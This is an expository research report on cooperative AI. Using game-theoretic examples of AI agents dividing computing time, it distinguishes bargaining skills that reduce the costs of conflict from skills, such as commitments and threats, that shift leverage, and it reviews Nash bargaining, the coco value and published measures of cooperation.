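# Cooperative skills in AI systems that make conflict cheaper, and those that add leverage

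## The distinction and the bargaining ideas it rests on

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, and the people and organisations that rely on them, can find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the skills the field should build: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and setting up institutions. These skills can also be used against others. An agent that understands its counterpart well can find the counterpart's weak spots as well as a deal that suits both sides. Several researchers have therefore tried to distinguish two effects a cooperative skill may have: reducing the losses from failed bargaining, and helping its holder get more out of everyone else. Many skills have both effects, and published accounts disagree on how to separate them.

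### Two agents and 100 units

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, can divide 100 units of time on their owners' shared computing cluster in any way they agree on. If the talks fail, the owners fall back on a clumsy arrangement that wastes most of the time and gives each agent 20 units. The payoffs that the parties get without an agreement, here 20 and 20, are called the *disagreement point*. Both agents would do better with a 50–50 split or a 75–25 split.

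*Conflict* here means an outcome of failed bargaining that every party likes less than some available agreement. Examples include wars, lawsuits and collapsed trade talks. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) define costly conflict in nearly the same way. They apply their definition after the fact, so a gamble that looked sensible beforehand still counts as conflict if it goes wrong. The *cost of conflict* is what the parties together lose when bargaining fails, compared with agreement. For A and B it is 100 − 40 = 60 units.

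*Leverage*, or bargaining power, is an agent's power to obtain a larger share for itself. An agent with more leverage can sustain a larger *demand*, which is the share it insists on. A common source of leverage is *commitment*, a binding and believable restriction on one's own later actions. If A can prove to B that it has bound itself to refuse anything under 70 units, B does best to accept 30, because it would get only 20 by refusing. Compared with an even division, A gains 20 units and B loses 20, so the total is unchanged. Commitments can also be conditional on what others do or commit to. For example, A might bind itself to accept 50 if B has done the same.

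Suppose both agents learn to end a failed negotiation quickly, so that each keeps 35 units instead of 20. Conflict then loses them 30 units in total instead of 60, and neither gains an advantage over the other. A skill whose main effect is to make conflict rarer or less destructive is a *cost-cutting skill*. The ability to bind oneself to 70 is a *leverage skill*, because its main effect is to raise its holder's share at the expense of others.

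Many skills fall between the two types. Suppose A alone arranges a backup that would leave it with 40 units after a breakdown. This reduces the combined loss from conflict from 60 units to 40, but it can also hurt B. If the agents split the gain from agreement evenly, so that each gets its fallback plus half of what remains, A's share rises from 50 to 60 and B's falls to 40.

What an agent can do does not determine how it will behave. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, an undated call for grant proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes *capabilities*, what a system can do, from *propensities*, what it tends to do. The foundation is a charity with $15 million in philanthropic backing that funds research in this field. An agent may be able to make binding threats but never make one. Developers could in principle train an agent not to use its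 leverage, but their customers may not want that. According to *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the foundation's online course, most people and companies would probably prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them to one that always puts the common good first.

### Why agents that would all gain from agreement still fail to reach it

Both agents gain from any division that leaves each with more than 20 units, so we need to explain why capable agents would ever end up with 20. The standard answers come from the study of war. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon defended three explanations of why rational states fight when a settlement would have spared both sides the losses of war. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to the settlement, or the prize may be impossible to divide. *Cooperation, Conflict, and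 Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) applies these explanations to powerful AI systems. It is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case outcomes of advanced AI.

Private information can make talks fail even when both sides reason well. Suppose B's fallback is either 20 units (weak) or 60 (strong), and only B knows which. A, whose own fallback is 20, makes one final offer. B will accept 60 in either case, which leaves A with 40. An offer just over 20 leaves A with almost 80 if B is weak, but a strong B refuses and A gets 20. If q is the probability that B is weak, the low offer yields A about 80q + 20(1 − q) on average, which exceeds 40 when q is above one third. A then rationally takes the risk. If B turns out to be strong, the talks fail, although a division of 35 for A and 65 for B would have left both better off. B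 cannot prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

A lack of commitment power can prevent an agreement even when both sides know everything. Suppose that an even division requires B to hand over its access keys first, after which A could take 90 units and leave B with 10. A promises to take only 50, but B has no reason to believe the promise. B therefore refuses and gets 20 units, which is better than the 10 it expects from trusting A. A better ability to commit would help both agents here, so commitment is not only a source of leverage. Clifton points to a human parallel in court-enforced contracts, which seem to have made large gains from trade possible.

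Clifton gives little weight to indivisible stakes because of an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. One would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs each side *c*, so they expect *pd* − *c* and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* from fighting. If they can agree on *p*, perhaps because both trust the same war simulator, they can draw lots at those odds instead. Their expected payoffs are then *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each saves *c*. For the computing agents, *d* = 100, *p* = ½ and *c* = 30, so a fight leaves each with 20 on average and a coin toss leaves each with 50. The lottery doesn't change the gap between the two sides' expected payoffs, (2*p* − 1)*d*. The ability to run such a simulation and trust its result is therefore close to a pure cost-cutting skill.

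In some settings, a skill that makes war less destructive could also make it more likely. Clifton reports a 2011 result by Fey and Ramsay about two sides that know the costs of war but not each other's strength, and that may each reject a proposed settlement. Under their assumptions, a peaceful settlement exists only if the costs of war are high enough, because the settlement has to satisfy even the strongest version of each side. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units. If the strongest version of each would expect 60 units from fighting, no division satisfies both. If higher costs reduce that figure to 50, an even division does. The definition of a cost-cutting skill includes both rarer and milder conflict, and a skill could achieve the second at the expense of the first.

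Another cause of failure, not on Fearon's list, is *incompatible demands*. Clifton traces it to agents that commit at the same time, and models it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done so too. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026, gives an AI example. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but some time passes before either can verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in 60%, which adds up to 120% of the resource.

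One remedy is for each AI to commit to 60% but back down if the other has made a clashing commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough, because an agent may expect the other side to see the escape clause and exploit it by demanding more, and so may decide to stay rigid.

This kind of failure deserves particular attention for AI because it can happen even without Fearon's causes. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a June 2026 post, DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that nobody holds private information. The agents in the model can still lock in incompatible demands of 50% and 70% and end up in conflict. Better verification and more honest disclosure would therefore not by themselves guarantee agreement.

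Suppose two agents dividing the 100 units each choose between a hard demand of 70 and a softer approach, without seeing the other's choice. Two soft agents get 50 each. A hard agent facing a soft one gets 70 and leaves it 30, and two hard agents get 20 each. This game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone, in which each agent chooses at random and plays hard with probability two thirds. Both agents then play hard, and the talks fail, four times in nine. Each agent expects about 37 units, compared with the 50 it would get if both were always soft.

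Suppose next that a new skill raises the payoff from failure to 25 units each. The hard demand is now less risky, so in the corresponding equilibrium each agent makes it with probability four fifths. The talks then fail 64% of the time, and each agent expects only 34 units. Both agents are worse off than before because milder conflict leads them to make the hard demand more often.

The figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Clifton suggests that this kind of randomising equilibrium may be a reasonable measure of what players expect from a game of Chicken. DiGiovanni does not assume that AI bargainers will be in equilibrium, because their beliefs about each other's commitments may be badly calibrated. The incentive in the example exists either way, because an agent with less to fear from a breakdown has, other things equal, less reason to moderate its demand.

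### Three published forms of the distinction

Dafoe and colleagues asked near the end of their December 2020 survey whether some capabilities are disproportionately useful for Pareto-improving cooperation, as opposed to coercion. A change is Pareto-improving if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. They define coercion as an actor's efforts to get something from another through threats or force.

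They had reason to put it as a question, because the two uses overlap closely in their own examples. Commitment makes both promises and threats credible. An agent learning to communicate with partners whose interests partly oppose its own must learn to send messages that others believe are honest, and a deceiver needs the same ability. Coercion can also support cooperation. Parties to a legal contract, for example, trust each other partly because each has agreed to be punished for a breach.

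Still, Dafoe and colleagues name some candidates for the beneficial side of the distinction. One is "cheap talk", communication that uses no resources and binds nobody, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it no good on balance. That argument seems to hold only for an agent that can tell when the channel does more harm than good, and a skilled deceiver will try to keep the agent from noticing. Other candidates are trusted mediators, reputation systems, and hardware that can verify observations, all of which may favour honest disclosure over deception.

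Clifton and Martin (2022) drew the distinction differently in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a seminar on the strategy of the Cooperative AI Foundation given on 10 March 2022. They argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". A *dual-use skill* is useful for cooperation but also for coercion, deception or exploitation; the term goes back to Cold War export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Clifton and Martin said that one cannot tell whether such a strategy is working without a rigorous definition and a way to measure it, and they described their own work on both as early-stage.

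The Cooperative AI Foundation has adopted this version. Its stated mission is to fund work that raises "the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI" for everyone's benefit, and it wants significant progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on dual-use ones. This aim is called *differential progress*, or advancing beneficial capabilities faster than harmful or dual-use ones. It is an older idea about the order in which societies should develop technologies, applied to cooperation.

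The change of wording from 2020 to 2022 affects which harms count. Dafoe and colleagues ask what one agent can use a skill to do to another, and they treat harm to outsiders, such as the customers of a price-fixing ring, as a separate danger called exclusion and collusion. A test of social welfare includes outsiders from the start, but it may also be more lenient towards pure transfers. If A uses a threat to move the division from 50/50 to 70/30, A has coerced B, but the total is still 100, so a measure of welfare that only adds up payoffs would show no loss. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists disempowering other agents among the dual-use purposes it worries about, so it presumably has something richer than a sum in mind, but it does not say what. It also does not specify which environments belong to the "wide range", and a skill can pass or fail depending on that choice.

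The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda of April 2026 contains a third form of the distinction. The center's *Research overview* describes Clifton's 2020 agenda as still influential, especially on this line of work. DiGiovanni writes more about bargaining methods than about skills in general. These methods, called safe Pareto improvements, are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni favors them because they can reduce the costs of conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring the agents to agree on what is fair.

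On this view, an intervention should not change an agent's demands, because an agent that demands more is more likely to clash with others, and others can exploit one that demands less. The condition would rule out the result in the example above, where a milder breakdown tempted both agents to demand more. But an agent that would have obtained 70 units through superior leverage still gets 70, and the method protects its weaker counterpart only from the breakdown. Someone who cares about how the parties divide the gains, as well as about waste, will find that inadequate.

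The ability to enter into binding contracts with several parties shows how much the three versions differ. Dafoe and colleagues suggest, again as a question, that multilateral commitments such as legal contracts may favour cooperation more than unilateral commitments do, presumably because every party has to sign a contract, whereas A can bind itself to a demand of 70 without asking B. Contracting would then count as cooperative in their version, though they note collusion as a separate hazard.

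The verdict is less certain under the foundation's version. Two sellers can use the same ability to fix their prices. If price-fixing brings them 20 units and costs their customers 30, social welfare falls. Contracting still does a great deal of good in trades without such victims, so whether it meets the foundation's criterion depends on how many opportunities for collusion the "wide range of environments" contains. A cautious reader would probably call contracting dual-use.

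Under the Center's version of the distinction, whether a contract qualifies depends on its terms. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which both keep their original demands and, if these clash, accept the result of a simulated fight instead of a real one. The contract reduces the losses from conflict without changing the demands, so it qualifies. A contract that fixes an even division in advance prevents conflict equally well. But if A would otherwise have held out for 70 and got it, A gets 20 units less under the contract, and bargaining power has shifted. Both contracts use the same skill. A funder who wanted to support only the beneficial kind of skill would have to choose between these versions of the distinction before deciding whether contracting deserved support.

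The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the matter as unsettled. In its call for proposals, it still seeks to fund theoretical and empirical research on how far the differential development of beneficial cooperative capabilities is possible. Such research might assess whether a given capability helps or harms cooperation on balance, in general or in particular settings. The foundation also says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that distinguish desirable from undesirable uses of a capability, which suggests that its current ones are not yet good enough.

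The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, another unit of its course, is more pessimistic about finding skills that are safe in themselves. It classes as dual-use essentially all capabilities that let an agent influence others' learning, behaviour or understanding of the world. It says nobody has a clear answer yet about what differential development would look like in cooperative AI. Researchers in the field tend to weigh the risks each time they choose a direction of work or decide whether to publish. The foundation advises them to consult safety-minded colleagues when in doubt, since publication is hard to undo.

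## Defining and measuring the two effects of a skill

Sorting skills by their main effect requires measuring and comparing both effects. A skill can change the chance that a negotiation ends in conflict, what each agent gets if it does, and how the agents divide the 100 units if they agree. The working measures below combine these three quantities. They are new to this report but rest on standard bargaining theory.

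### Three quantities

Let q be the probability of conflict, and let d1 and d2 be the payoffs that agents 1 and 2 (A and B in the earlier example) get from conflict. Agreement is worth 100 units in total, so conflict reduces the joint payoff by 100 − d1 − d2, and the expected joint loss is q(100 − d1 − d2).

The best-known theory for predicting how bargainers split a surplus is the *Nash bargaining solution*. It picks the shares u1 and u2 that maximize (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), the product of the two agents' gains over conflict. When the shares must add up to 100, the gains add up to the surplus, 100 − d1 − d2. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each agent gets its conflict payoff plus half of the surplus. Agent 1's share is therefore (100 + d1 − d2)/2.

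Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two ways to reach a solution. One starts from general properties that a solution should have, and the other from a model of the negotiation. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, summarizes the first approach by describing Nash's solution as the only one that wastes nothing, treats agents in identical positions identically, does not depend on the units in which each agent counts its payoffs, and stays the same when agreements the agents would not have chosen become unavailable.

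Suppose q = 0.2 and conflict gives each agent 20 units. The expected joint loss is 0.2 × 60 = 12, the split is 50/50, and each agent expects 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 units. If both agents then learn to end failed talks quickly, which raises both conflict payoffs to 40, the expected loss falls to 4, the split stays at 50/50, and each agent expects 48 units.

If only agent 1 learns to do this, the split moves to 60/40, as it did with A's backup. The expected loss still falls, to 8, but agent 1's expected payoff is now 56 units, while agent 2's drops from 44 to 36. The same skill is cost-cutting when both agents have it and adds leverage when only one does.

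Any change in the two agents' expected payoffs is the sum of a *common gain*, which both receive equally, and a *transfer*, which one agent gains and the other loses. The one-sided skill raises agent 1's expected payoff by 12 units and lowers agent 2's by 8, so the common gain is 2 and the transfer is 10. The table applies this split to several skills, each compared with the starting position.

| What the skill changes | Expected joint loss | Split | Expected payoffs | Common gain | Transfer to agent 1 |
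|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting position) | 12 | 50/50 | 44, 44 | – | – |
| Both conflict payoffs rise to 40 | 4 | 50/50 | 48, 48 | 4 | 0 |
| Only agent 1's rises to 40 | 8 | 60/40 | 56, 36 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent 1 can push agent 2's down to 0 | 16 | 60/40 | 52, 32 | −2 | 10 |
| Chance of conflict falls to 0.1 | 6 | 50/50 | 47, 47 | 3 | 0 |

A backup for agent 1 and a threat against agent 2 produce the same 60/40 split. But when talks fail, the backup saves 4 units in expectation while the threat destroys 4, so looking only at the agreements would miss the difference between the two skills.

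The table also makes it possible to define "main effect" precisely. Agent 2 loses whenever the transfer to agent 1 is larger than the common gain. So with two agents, calling a skill cost-cutting only when its common gain exceeds its transfer means requiring that both agents gain. This standard is fairly demanding. The one-sided backup reduces waste but still fails it by a wide margin.

These figures hold q fixed, which is the weakest assumption in the scheme. Nash's theory describes bargainers who always agree, so conflict must have another source, such as private information or clashing commitments. If agents raise their demands when conflict becomes less damaging, q will rise too. With both conflict payoffs at 40, the expected loss returns to 12 if q reaches 60%.

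### How evenly the agents must share the skill

Many cases fall between both agents having a skill and only one having it. Suppose a skill raises agent 1's conflict payoff by x and agent 2's by y. Agent 2's expected payoff then changes by ((1 + q)y − (1 − q)x)/2, so agent 2 benefits only if y is more than (1 − q)/(1 + q) times x. At q = 0.2 that fraction is two thirds, so if agent 1's conflict payoff rises by 20 units, agent 2's must rise by more than 13.3 for agent 2 to end up better off.

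At q = 0.05 the fraction is about 0.9. The agents must share the skill more evenly when conflict is rarer, because making conflict less harmful helps only when talks fail, while a change in the agents' relative fallbacks affects the terms of every agreement. A skill for coping with failed talks is therefore most likely to work as leverage between agents whose talks seldom fail.

Agents may also acquire such a skill when both would be better off if neither did. Suppose each agent must spend 6 units to learn it. An agent that learns alone expects 56 − 6 = 50, compared with 44 if neither learns. An agent whose counterpart has learned expects 36 without the skill and 48 − 6 = 42 with it. Each agent therefore does better by learning, whether or not the other does, and both end up with 42 units, 2 fewer than if neither had learned. The skill is cost-cutting when shared, but here learning it takes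 more than the 4 units it saves each agent.

### Kalai and Kalai's decomposition

The common gain and the transfer closely resemble a method that the computer scientist Adam Kalai and the game theorist Ehud Kalai developed for two-player games in general. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, consider games whose players can make binding agreements and pay each other. If some outcome gives the players a and b, it can be written as

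(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

Doing this for every outcome splits the game into two parts. In the common-interest part, the players always receive the same amount. The other part is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Kalai and Kalai's proposed solution, the *coco value* (short for cooperative-competitive), gives each player the highest payoff from the common-interest part plus the amount that player can guarantee itself in the zero-sum part.

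Their main example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. Seller 1 earns $1 per hot dog and seller 2 earns $2, and if they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. The best total is $240, with seller 1 at the airport and seller 2 at the beach, so the common-interest part is worth $120 each. In the zero-sum part, both go to the beach, where seller 2 makes $100 and seller 1 makes $50. Half the difference, $25, is added to seller 2's $120 and subtracted from seller 1's, which gives coco values of $145 for seller 2 and $95 for seller 1. The sellers reach these values by choosing the places that give the best total and having seller 2 pay seller 1 $55.

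Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions agree with this solution once players can make side payments. The formula for the computing agents, (100 + d1 − d2)/2, is an instance of it, since it equals half of the best total plus half of the difference between the conflict payoffs. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) extends the decomposition to bargaining solutions. Among solutions that adjust correctly when an agent's units change, only Nash's satisfies the resulting axiom.

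This suggests a general way to classify a skill: compute the two parts of a game with and without it, and see which part it improves. The method works well for some leverage skills. In the 2011 working paper behind their article, Kalai and Kalai describe a manufacturer and a distributor who share the profit from an item equally. The manufacturer then finds an outside buyer. For each dollar by which that buyer's price exceeds the production cost, the manufacturer gains 50 cents and the distributor loses 50 cents, up to the point where the distributor is no longer needed. Until then the two still trade, so the outside buyer creates no value and the effect is pure leverage.

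The method fails for skills that make conflict less harmful, because the coco value is calculated as if the players always reach the best available agreement. If both conflict payoffs again rise from 20 to 40, the best total is still 100 and neither agent gains an advantage, so the coco value stays at 50 each. It misses the 8 units that the skill saves in expectation. The table above captures them by applying the same arithmetic to the agents' expected payoffs, including those from conflict, to calculate the common gains and transfers.

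The method also has trouble with commitment. One of Kalai and Kalai's axioms is that a player can never gain by losing an option. They illustrate it with two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that one gets 1 and the other gets 5; otherwise both get nothing. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other still has reason to water, so the one who can't water could hope for 5. Each would then want to be the first to break their own sprinkler. The coco value is 3 each whether or not a sprinkler is broken, which removes the temptation. Kalai and Kalai defend this by noting that the other neighbour can also commit, for instance by irrevocably telling a gardener to water only in return for a $4 payment.

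That defence works when both sides can bind themselves. If only agent 1 can, it may commit to a demand of 70 and get it, even though neither agent's conflict payoff has changed. Neither the coco value nor the Nash formula would show any leverage here. Classifying a skill therefore requires observing the actual split rather than deducing it from the conflict payoffs.

Kalai and Kalai say their theory covers only two players who care about expected money, can enforce agreements, and can check afterwards what the payoffs were. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) likewise notes that players can attain the coco value if they can transfer payoffs to each other. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the idea to more players by setting each possible coalition against everyone outside it. This extension matters for skills such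 as price-fixing, where the two bargainers gain at the expense of people outside the negotiation.

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) instead splits each game into four components, one of which is equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of two agents can take an action that earns it 1 unit and leaves the other unaffected. If we add each agent's earnings to the other's payoff, their interests coincide, and if we subtract them instead, their interests are opposed. Neither change affects what an agent gains by acting, so the incentives are the same in all three games. A division based on incentives will therefore not always match one based on payoffs. Kalai and Kalai's division, which is based on payoffs, seems better for sorting skills, because the aim is to find out what each agent ends up with.

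### Skills that change class

Some skills change both the chance of conflict and the split. Suppose agent 1 becomes good at brinkmanship, so that it gets 70 units when talks succeed, but talks now fail 40% of the time. Agent 1 expects 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 units, 6 more than before. Agent 2 expects 26, which is 18 fewer. The common gain is −6 and the transfer is 12, so this is a wasteful leverage skill.

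A skill that prevents conflict is harder to classify. Suppose agent 1 learns to predict exactly which offers agent 2 will accept, and talks no longer fail. This saves 12 units, a common gain of 6. If agent 1 uses these predictions only to avoid breakdowns, the split stays at 50/50 and both agents benefit. If it also uses them to bargain harder, agent 2 breaks even at a split of 56/44 and loses if its share is any smaller. At 75/25, agent 2 expects 19 units fewer than when talks sometimes failed. The skill is the same in all these cases, so its class depends on how hard agent 1 bargains.

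A skill's effect also depends on the counterpart. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Deeper planning greatly increased cooperation when an agent expected its partner to reciprocate strongly, but could modestly reduce it when the agent expected little or negative reciprocity. According to the paper, planning adds no concern for others and only makes an agent more sensitive to the long-run consequences it predicts. Two researchers who tested planning against different kinds of partners could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

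The effects of a skill can depend on who else has it, as Kalai and Kalai's example of two hot-dog sellers shows. In one version of the game, sunny and cloudy days are equally likely, and the beach has 200 customers on sunny days and none on cloudy days. When neither seller can forecast the weather, the coco values are $95 for seller 1 and $145 for seller 2, as before. If only seller 1 can forecast perfectly, the values become $115 and $145, so seller 1 gains and seller 2 loses nothing. If only seller 2 can, they become $85 and $175, which leaves seller 1 $10 worse off. If both can, they are $100 and $160, and both sellers are better off than when neither could forecast.

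The effect of learning to forecast also depends on the order in which the sellers learn. The first forecaster raises the total by $20, because under the agreement the sellers share what they know. The second adds nothing to the total and takes $15 from the other seller. By this measure, the first seller's skill is partly a shared benefit, and the second's is purely leverage. This assumes that the sellers share their forecasts honestly. If they don't, a second forecaster might add to the total.

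A skill's class can depend on the theory of bargaining, even when the skill, the holder and the counterpart are fixed. The Nash solution gives each agent its conflict payoff plus half of the surplus. One could instead treat the conflict payoff as a floor. If agent 1 could walk away with 40 but would get 50 by staying, its threat to leave is not very believable, and the split might remain 50/50. Agent 1 would then expect 48 units and agent 2 would still expect 44, whereas under the Nash solution the one-sided backup reduced agent 2's expected payoff by 8 units.

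Bargaining theory uses both treatments, sometimes together. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, subtract each individual's disagreement payoff, as Nash did, but treat what a coalition could obtain on its own as a constraint on the outcome. Which treatment suits AI agents probably depends partly on whether an agent falls back on its alternative when talks fail or has to give up a good offer to take it.

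Threats raise a similar problem. Nash (1953) extended his theory to situations where threats play a role, and Kalai and Kalai compare two ways of valuing them. Suppose player 1 can either leave both players with 2 units or cut player 2's payoff to zero. If punishing doesn't reduce player 1's own payoff, the coco value is 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If punishing would reduce player 1's payoff by more than player 2's, the coco value is 2 each, so the threat gives player 1 no advantage. The other method, which is based on what each player could secure separately against an opponent trying to harm it, gives 3 and 1 in both cases. An ability to inflict harm only at a greater loss to oneself therefore counts as leverage under this method but is worthless under the coco value.

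The theories diverge further when agents can't pay each other. In Kalai and Kalai's shorter paper, the hot-dog sellers have different margins and would earn $300 and $100 by competing at the beach. Without side payments, the Nash solution gives them $420 and $140 on average, while a rule that equalises their gains gives them $360 and $160. With side payments, both rules give them $440 and $240. The classification of a skill will therefore tend to depend less on the choice of theory where agents can pay each other. Such payments may be common among commercial AI agents and less common in disputes over territory or status.

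### What published measures of cooperation capture

Most published measures score an agent's behaviour, not its skills. In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) define cooperation by comparison with the outcome a self-interested actor would have brought about in a similar situation, given how the other agents behave and over a specified horizon. This comparison keeps an agent from getting credit for help that was simply in its own interest. They compute the measure by reducing the game to a single-agent planning problem.

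The measure is of limited use here because its self-interested baseline already includes the agent's leverage. An agent with a strong fallback that insists on 60 units acts roughly as a self-interested actor would, so it should score about zero, the same as a weaker agent that insists on 50. If the strong agent settles for 50, it should score higher than the weak one, although agent 2 receives 50 units either way. The measure can show whether an agent refrains from using its leverage, but it was not designed to show whether giving the agent that leverage was a good idea.

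*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes the Intended Cooperation Value, which measures how an agent's actions affect its teammates' empowerment, roughly their ability to pursue their own ends. For example, an agent gets credit for opening a path for a teammate. Measuring effects on others is useful because a one-sided gain in leverage could show up as a loss of options for the counterpart. But the measure is meant for teammates, and part of it concerns how uncertain a teammate's decision is, which a credible threat can also reduce.

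A third approach is to choose the test settings carefully. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains with a wide range of partners and in a wide range of environments. It tests agents only in settings where an agent does well if and only if it can take up opportunities for mutual gain. Without this restriction, an agent's own payoff would be a poor guide to its cooperative intelligence. In the computing example, agent 1 gains 12 units if it alone has the breakdown skill but only 4 if it shares the skill, so a test that rewarded agent 1's payoff would favour the harmful arrangement. However, a good score in the restricted settings is little evidence of what the same skill would do in settings that reward exploitation.

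*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) studies people who delegate to AI agents. It requires that measures of alignment and capability can vary independently, both for single agents and for groups, and that agents with maximal capabilities achieve the highest possible welfare among themselves. Under the second requirement, collective capability depends on how much the group achieves, so an agent's skill at taking a larger share of a fixed total would not count towards it. This is sensible for a measure of cooperation, but it leaves out how much one agent gains at the others' expense.

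Two recent benchmarks focus on propensity. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) uses paired prompts about civic disputes to test separately whether a model can give cooperative help, whether it becomes manipulative under pressure, and whether it merely refuses, which does not count as cooperation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) scores cooperativeness differently depending on the agent's job. A procurement agent, for instance, can fail either by refusing to coordinate with a supplier or by absorbing the supplier's mistakes. Giving the counterpart everything is not the ideal on this scale, which seems right for an agent that represents someone.

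These measures were designed for other purposes, and none of them records the chance of conflict, the conflict payoffs and the split separately. They therefore could not distinguish a backup from a threat when both lead to a 60/40 split.

### Does the label belong to the skill?

The examples suggest that a skill's effect depends on the setting, including who holds the skill, whom they face, and how bargaining works. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a Cooperative AI Foundation paper by Cecilia Elena Tilli, takes a similar view of agents in general. It lists 27 properties that might help predict how interactions turn out, from the ability to model others to coerciveness. Tilli makes no claim about which are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and where it is deployed. She proposes studying how each property affects outcomes and testing how far particular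 agents have it.

For a bargaining skill, the first of these would mean comparing at least four cases: neither agent has the skill, only agent 1 has it, only agent 2 has it, and both have it. Experimenters would record the chance of conflict, the conflict payoffs and the split in each case. They would also need competent agents. Tilli warns that current agents may cooperate out of strategic incompetence, which could give false reassurance about how more capable ones will behave.

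One can still label a skill without naming a setting, but the label is then a kind of average across settings, and someone has to choose the weights. If one company will have the skill for years before its competitors do, the label should mostly reflect the one-sided effect. The shared effect matters more when a developer intends to release the skill to everyone at once.

Some skills avoid part of this problem because they are of no use to one agent alone. Settling a dispute by simulation, for example, requires both agents to accept the result. However, the terms on which they adopt the simulation can still favour one of them.

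## Commitment and punishment skills

An agent can gain leverage by giving up some of its own options. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

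The same ability lets an agent make promises. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company that no court could force to repay them. A hard demand and a promise differ mainly in who can release the agent from the commitment. The house buyer needs someone other than the seller to hold him to the bet, since the seller would gladly cancel it, whereas a borrower can commit directly to the lender, who wants the commitment to stand.

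Some threats work only when a promise comes with them. A target has no reason to pay an extortionist who will do the damage anyway, so the extortionist must commit both to doing harm if the target refuses and to holding back if the target pays. Schelling analyzed a game with this structure in which the threat achieves nothing on its own. Agents that get better at making promises may therefore get better at extortion.

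### Unilateral, conditional and joint commitments

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish *unilateral* commitments, which one agent can make alone, from *multilateral* ones, such as signed contracts, which take effect only when several parties consent. They also distinguish *conditional* commitments from *unconditional* ones, which fix an action whatever happens.

Unilateral, unconditional commitments are probably the easiest to make, since an agent often needs only to take a step that is hard to reverse. They can be harmless or even helpful, as when a large firm commits to a technical standard that smaller firms can then plan around. Conditional commitments are harder to construct but can do more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who promises unconditionally to cooperate is open to exploitation, whereas a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does gives the other player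 a reason to cooperate.

The two properties are not fully independent. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a set of unilateral, conditional commitments can be equivalent to a joint one. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, US states each commit to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

### A game of locking in demands

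Suppose agents A and B are dividing their 100 units of computing time, and each can lock in a demand for 60 before seeing whether the other has. If only one locks in its demand, the other accepts 40, because refusing would leave it with 20. If neither locks in, they split the units evenly. If both do, the talks fail. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B locks in 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
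| A locks in 60 | 20, 20 | 60, 40 |
| A stays flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If B locks with probability p, A expects 20p + 60(1 − p) from locking and 40p + 50(1 − p) from staying flexible. The two are equal at p = 1/3. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each therefore locks one time in three, and the talks fail one time in nine. Each agent expects 46.7 units, which is 3.3 fewer than if neither could commit. In two other equilibria, exactly one agent locks. These avoid conflict, but the agents would need a way to decide which of them gets the 60.

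If only A can lock, A gets 60 and B gets 40, a pure transfer of 10 units. Giving B the same ability replaces the transfer with waste. By contrast, the skill of ending failed talks quickly harmed the other agent when only one had it but helped both when they shared it.

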